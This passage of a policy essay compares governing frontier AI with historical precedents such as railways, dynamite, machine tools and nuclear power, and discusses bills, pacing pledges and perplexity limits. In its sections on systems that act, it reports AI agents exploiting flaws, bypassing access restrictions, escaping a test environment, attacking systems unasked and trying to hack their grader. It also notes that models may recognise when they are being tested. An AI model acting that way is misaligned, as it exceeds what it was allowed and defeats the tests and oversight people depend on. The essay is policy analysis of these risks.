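| Arrangement | What the state controls | Past example | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase on the seller's terms | Only what the contract allows | Most commercial software | Claude at the Department of War until February 2026 |
| Purchase for all lawful uses | How the military uses what it buys | Boeing's bombers | The department's policy since January 2026 |
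| License and inspection | Whether a company may operate or sell | Nuclear power stations after 1954 | Bills before Congress |
| Compulsory orders | What a company makes first, and for whom | Korean War production | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Part ownership | Some board decisions | Britain's majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, 1914 | The government's 2025 purchase of about a tenth of Intel, a chipmaker |
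| State-owned plants with private operators | Almost everything | Hanford and Oak Ridge | None for a frontier model |

So far the United States has relied mostly on contracts. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes records that The Intercept sued to obtain, which show how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Those terms let the military, rather than the company, decide how to use a model within the law. They don't protect the public if the law permits too much, and they give the government no say over models that a company keeps for itself.

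A state can secure a vital supply without running the business, as Britain did with oil. In 1914, as the Royal Navy was changing from coal to oil, the British government bought 51 percent of the company that produced oil in Persia. The government appointed two directors with a veto, which it intended to use only on matters such as foreign policy and naval contracts. A similar stake in an AI company could give a government a veto over, for example, the sale of model weights to another country. It would also give the government a financial interest in that company's success, which is awkward if the same government is supposed to inspect it.

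Three proposals in Congress would move the country toward licensing and inspection. The news site Transformer described them in December 2026, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is lighter than the others in that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take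 18 months to begin.

All three leave the companies with their owners, much as the 1954 act did for nuclear power stations. The argument from the bomb overlooks the option of a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. If this power is too dangerous for a private company, it may also be too dangerous for a president. However, a national ban would not bind other countries, and international control of the bomb failed over that problem.

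The White House has preferred to act through its own officials. On October 4 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. The choice of an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI would become a matter for the national security state. But a task force can't license models or take over companies unless Congress gives it the powers and the money. In November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". His administration has nonetheless tried to break one AI company over the terms of a contract.

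Patel would be uneasy about the bills too. He fears that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that an ambitious president could make them mean anything. A regulator might block a model that criticizes the president's tariffs by calling it manipulative, or one that refuses to help with surveillance by calling it a security threat. The Anthropic dispute makes this fear reasonable, since officials used a law against saboteurs to punish Anthropic even though the company had offered to help them replace it.

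It also shows that officials can do this without any AI law, because Hegseth could choose between two vague statutes that weren't about AI. A licensing law could be narrower. It could list the dangers that justify blocking a model, such as measurable help with making a biological weapon, and give the company a hearing before the decision takes effect, which Anthropic never got. It could also forbid officials to consider a model's political views. Patel is right that nobody has yet written such a law well, but the risk that worries him exists under the current statutes too.

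Government evaluators inside the companies would be useful to people on both sides of this argument. Thompson and Patel agree that a single company with decisive power would be intolerable, but they disagree about how likely that is. Without evaluators, the government might not learn that one company had pulled far ahead until the company chose to reveal it. Evaluators could tell Congress while there was still time to debate what to do.

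## What does AI have that neither precedent had?

If evaluators reported that one AI company had pulled far ahead, Congress might try to slow it down, but the company would have shareholders and lenders with money at stake. Roosevelt could have stopped the Manhattan Project with an order, and investors would hardly have noticed. AI companies also sell their models to the public, and those models can take actions nobody asked for and help build their own successors. The Manhattan Project had none of these features, but the Industrial Revolution had more of them than people usually remember.

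### Debt and share prices

*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that AI is not a second Manhattan Project because it is financed differently. Tooze writes that the bombmakers wrestled with their souls, whereas "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel today's dangerous technologies. (Junk bonds are high-interest debts of risky borrowers.) He adds that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. Esteban Actis, the colleague who made this point to him, went further, writing that the American economy would collapse if the AI boom stopped.

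AI shares fell a long way that autumn even though nobody had stopped the boom. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Jason Furman estimated that AI construction and the share boom together had raised American GDP by about 0.6 percent, which also makes "collapse" look like too strong a word. Losing that much output would hurt, but it would become a disaster only if lenders failed one after another, a risk Furman's figure doesn't cover.

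The fall in shares is only a partial test, because investors sold because they doubted AI's returns, not because a government had halted it. Reuters reported that they also feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centers. That fear supports Tooze, because people who expect to lose money from regulation have a reason to fight it.

Investors don't seem to punish every pause, though. On November 30 Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier. The shares had dipped below their initial price of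 $83 the week before the disclosure. They rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters. But one morning's reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would respond if a company stopped training altogether.

Railways are a much better precedent than the bomb for this kind of finance. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction continued because buyers of new shares had typically paid only a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Spending on railways peaked in 1847, two years after the shares did. In 1850 Parliament made it easier for companies to abandon lines they had promised to build. The crash ruined many investors and led companies to cancel some railways,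 but by then Britain had a national network.

The railways also show how investors can weaken regulation. In 1844 William Gladstone, then the trade minister, proposed a bill giving the government wide powers over new lines, including a right to buy them. The railway companies lobbied against it, and Parliament passed a much weaker version. A government would probably find it easier to win strong powers over AI companies before millions of savers own their shares.

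Private finance may not be the main obstacle to stopping, however. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, yet it continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for not stopping AI, which are its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The head of a newly listed company would be unlikely to name his shareholders as a reason, but both of the stated reasons would still apply if the state owned every AI company.

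### Do historical comparisons console?

Tooze objects more broadly to historical comparisons, including those with fascism and the Cold War. He argues that when people are uncertain, they reach for a story whose ending they already know to be bearable. Fascism lost, and the superpowers managed the arms race. People talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which barely appear in the film *Oppenheimer*. He thinks the comfort of these stories leads people to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

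Another reason to think he is right about the worst dangers is that people can only study catastrophes that someone survived, so no precedent can end with everyone's death. Anyone who uses past technologies to estimate the risk from AI will therefore find no case of extinction, whether extinction is likely or not.

Many comparisons are not consoling. The handloom weavers' history is miserable, and Roberto Tallarita used the atomic physicists to argue that someone will very probably build superintelligence. Tooze himself relies on old stories. He describes AI as a combination of *Dr. Strangelove*, a satire about nuclear war, the greedy financier of *Wall Street*, and some of *The Big Short*, a film about the 2008 financial crisis. Combining precedents seems a reasonable way to describe something new, as long as people check each part separately and don't leave out Hiroshima.

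### The decision to release a model

The head of an AI company can decide alone to release a dangerous model. Gibbons compares this power to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

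The comparison shows how much depends on one person, but requiring a second person's approval would do less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Only the president can order the launch of American missiles, so requiring the vice president's agreement would cover every launch. If Anthropic needed a second signature and took an extra month to get it, OpenAI could release a similar model in the meantime. To cover every AI release, the second signature would have to come from a body with authority over all the companies.

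Nobody can recall a launched missile, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or block a dangerous use, unless it has published the weights. Gibbons quotes two writers in Foreign Affairs who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a general capability that its users can improve.

Dynamite is a closer analogy for AI. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 and sold it to mines and railway builders around the world. In the 1880s Irish republicans used it to bomb London. Britain had licensed explosives factories and stores since 1875. In 1883 it made possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances a serious crime, but it did not ban dynamite or nationalize the business.

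An AI company that keeps its model weights private has more control over its customers than Alfred Nobel had over his, because it can see their requests and refuse them. If it publishes the weights, it has less control than he did, because a stick of dynamite explodes once, while anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using them. The licensing of explosives is therefore a useful precedent for models that companies host themselves, but both it and the history of the atomic bomb offer little help with published models.

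### Systems that act

A model can also cause trouble inside the company that built it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House. It says the cases it has found had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

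Claude need not have wanted to do harm to act this way. Developers train models to finish tasks, and getting around an obstacle is often a way to finish one. No bomb or loom ever did anything similar. People put bricks on the safety valves of mill boilers, but an AI system might get around its safeguards itself.

Several lessons from the precedents depend on machines that can't act on their own or recognize when they are being tested. The fences and guards at Los Alamos were meant to control people. An AI company needs those too, but it also has to restrict the model. Nationalizing the company would change who restricts the model, but not how the model behaves. Boiler inspections worked because a boiler can't tell when it is being inspected. A model may be able to tell that it is in a test, so passing one is weaker evidence that it will behave well afterward.

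AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) are in some ways more like employees than like either precedent. Companies have long used separate approvals and surprise audits to limit the damage any one person can do, and they can use the same controls on agents. But agents can work faster than people, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them as it does a dishonest clerk. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and a fault in the model will be in every copy.

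Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries about this combination. He describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that AI's capabilities will grow faster than developers improve its behavior, which is why he wants to slow down.

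### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei also worries about how fast AI is advancing. He wrote in September that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Machines helped make better machines during the Industrial Revolution too. James Watt could not get cylinders round enough to hold steam until the 1770s, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that bored them accurately. Wilkinson then used one of the first Watt engines to blow air into an iron furnace. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut very accurate screws, which engineers could use to build better lathes.

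Machine tools like Maudslay's lathe raised the quality of machinery for decades without the process running out of control, because a person still had to think of every improvement. A lathe could cut a better screw but couldn't design a better lathe. An AI model can suggest a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result. People still decide what to work on and check the answers, but AI is doing more and more of the work that, in Maudslay's workshop, could go only as fast as the engineers.

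A nuclear chain reaction seems to be a more alarming parallel, and a popular one. Parekh illustrates his post with an animation of Amodei lowering control rods into a loop of AI research. If each split nucleus causes *k* others to split, the number splitting after *n* generations is *k*ⁿ. If *k* were 2, the reaction would split about a kilogram of uranium in 80 generations, which would take less than a millionth of a second.

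The parallel between a nuclear chain reaction and AI that speeds up AI research fails because a chain reaction repeats the same event. A neutron in the eightieth generation is no better at splitting nuclei than one in the first. Physicists can calculate *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from the amount, shape and purity of the fuel, and the explosion ends when it blows the fuel apart. But each AI model differs from the one before it, and nobody can calculate how much it will speed up work on the next. AI progress doesn't use up fuel, though it can run short of chips or of ideas that are easy to find.

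Suppose that a company takes 12 months to build a model, and that each model cuts the time needed for an equally large next step by 20 percent. The steps would take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7 and so on. If nothing limited this, the total time for infinitely many steps would be

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

which is absurd. If training and testing can never take less than three months, the acceleration ends after seven steps, or about four years. The company would then be improving its models four times as fast as it did at first, but no longer speeding up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, it might never get that far. Much therefore depends on the slowest step that AI can't shorten.

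A government or a company could also add a slow step deliberately. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. He likens the wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level.

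On that assumption, 14-day waiting periods would add 84 days in total over six generations. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so this falls well short of his own standard. Parekh notes that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add about a year to a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

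### Differences of degree

A skeptic could say none of this is new. Railways had speculators, the public could buy dynamite, and lathes made parts for other lathes. Guard dogs are a partial precedent for things that act on their own, since a dog can bite the wrong person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology is consistent with this argument.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that general-purpose advances have often mattered more than particular weapons, a view they share with Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. The marine chronometer, for example, was a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well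 armed forces absorb it. They suggest that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together and governments spent decades rethinking security and had a good deal of luck.

But the same paper shows that a difference of degree can matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which can deter a nuclear attack only if enemies can't find them. In this scenario, before the twelfth submarine was first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to face at the end of its service life. Faster research is not new, but no navy could replace its submarines quickly enough to keep up.

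The financing and public release of AI mostly have precedents, and railways and explosives offer lessons there that governments can use. History is a weaker guide to AI systems that get around restrictions and help design their successors. During the Manhattan Project and the Industrial Revolution, only people could do those things, so a government that controlled the people also controlled the technology.

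### A limit on how far AI can exceed people

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls building smarter AI imperative, but it proposes "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

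OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, which was also why some mill owners asked for factory inspectors in 1833. The company says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a restricted test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal gives no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair description until someone names one.

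OpenAI does suggest a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives each possible next piece of text a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so companies would set a limit by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity.

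A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a limit on chips because it would still apply however few chips a company used. A chip limit would have to keep getting stricter as methods improved.

But perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend their time at the limit finding better ways to train models.

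A limit on pretraining could miss much of the progress in AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A pretraining limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

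In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models with published weights to estimate how much a limit on pretraining might slow AI. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best of these models overall (likely range 35 to 75 percent). At that speed, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts the figure would apply to the leading companies. If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more chips and researchers into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller.

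Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model's abilities compare with people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next piece of text. Models passed humans on this measure long before they could do most office jobs, and no perplexity score corresponds to the level of a human scientist. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so nobody can say what a model at the next limit could do.

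Companies' scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different documents. Outside evaluators could solve this by running every company's model on the same secret text and calculating the score per character. They would still need a separate measure for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan writes that the danger to avoid is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and perplexity doesn't measure that directly. Lorica would pay at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Evaluators inside a company could time the same research projects with and without its newest model. If the model cut months of work to days and nobody could check what it had done, that would be a good reason to wait, whatever its perplexity.
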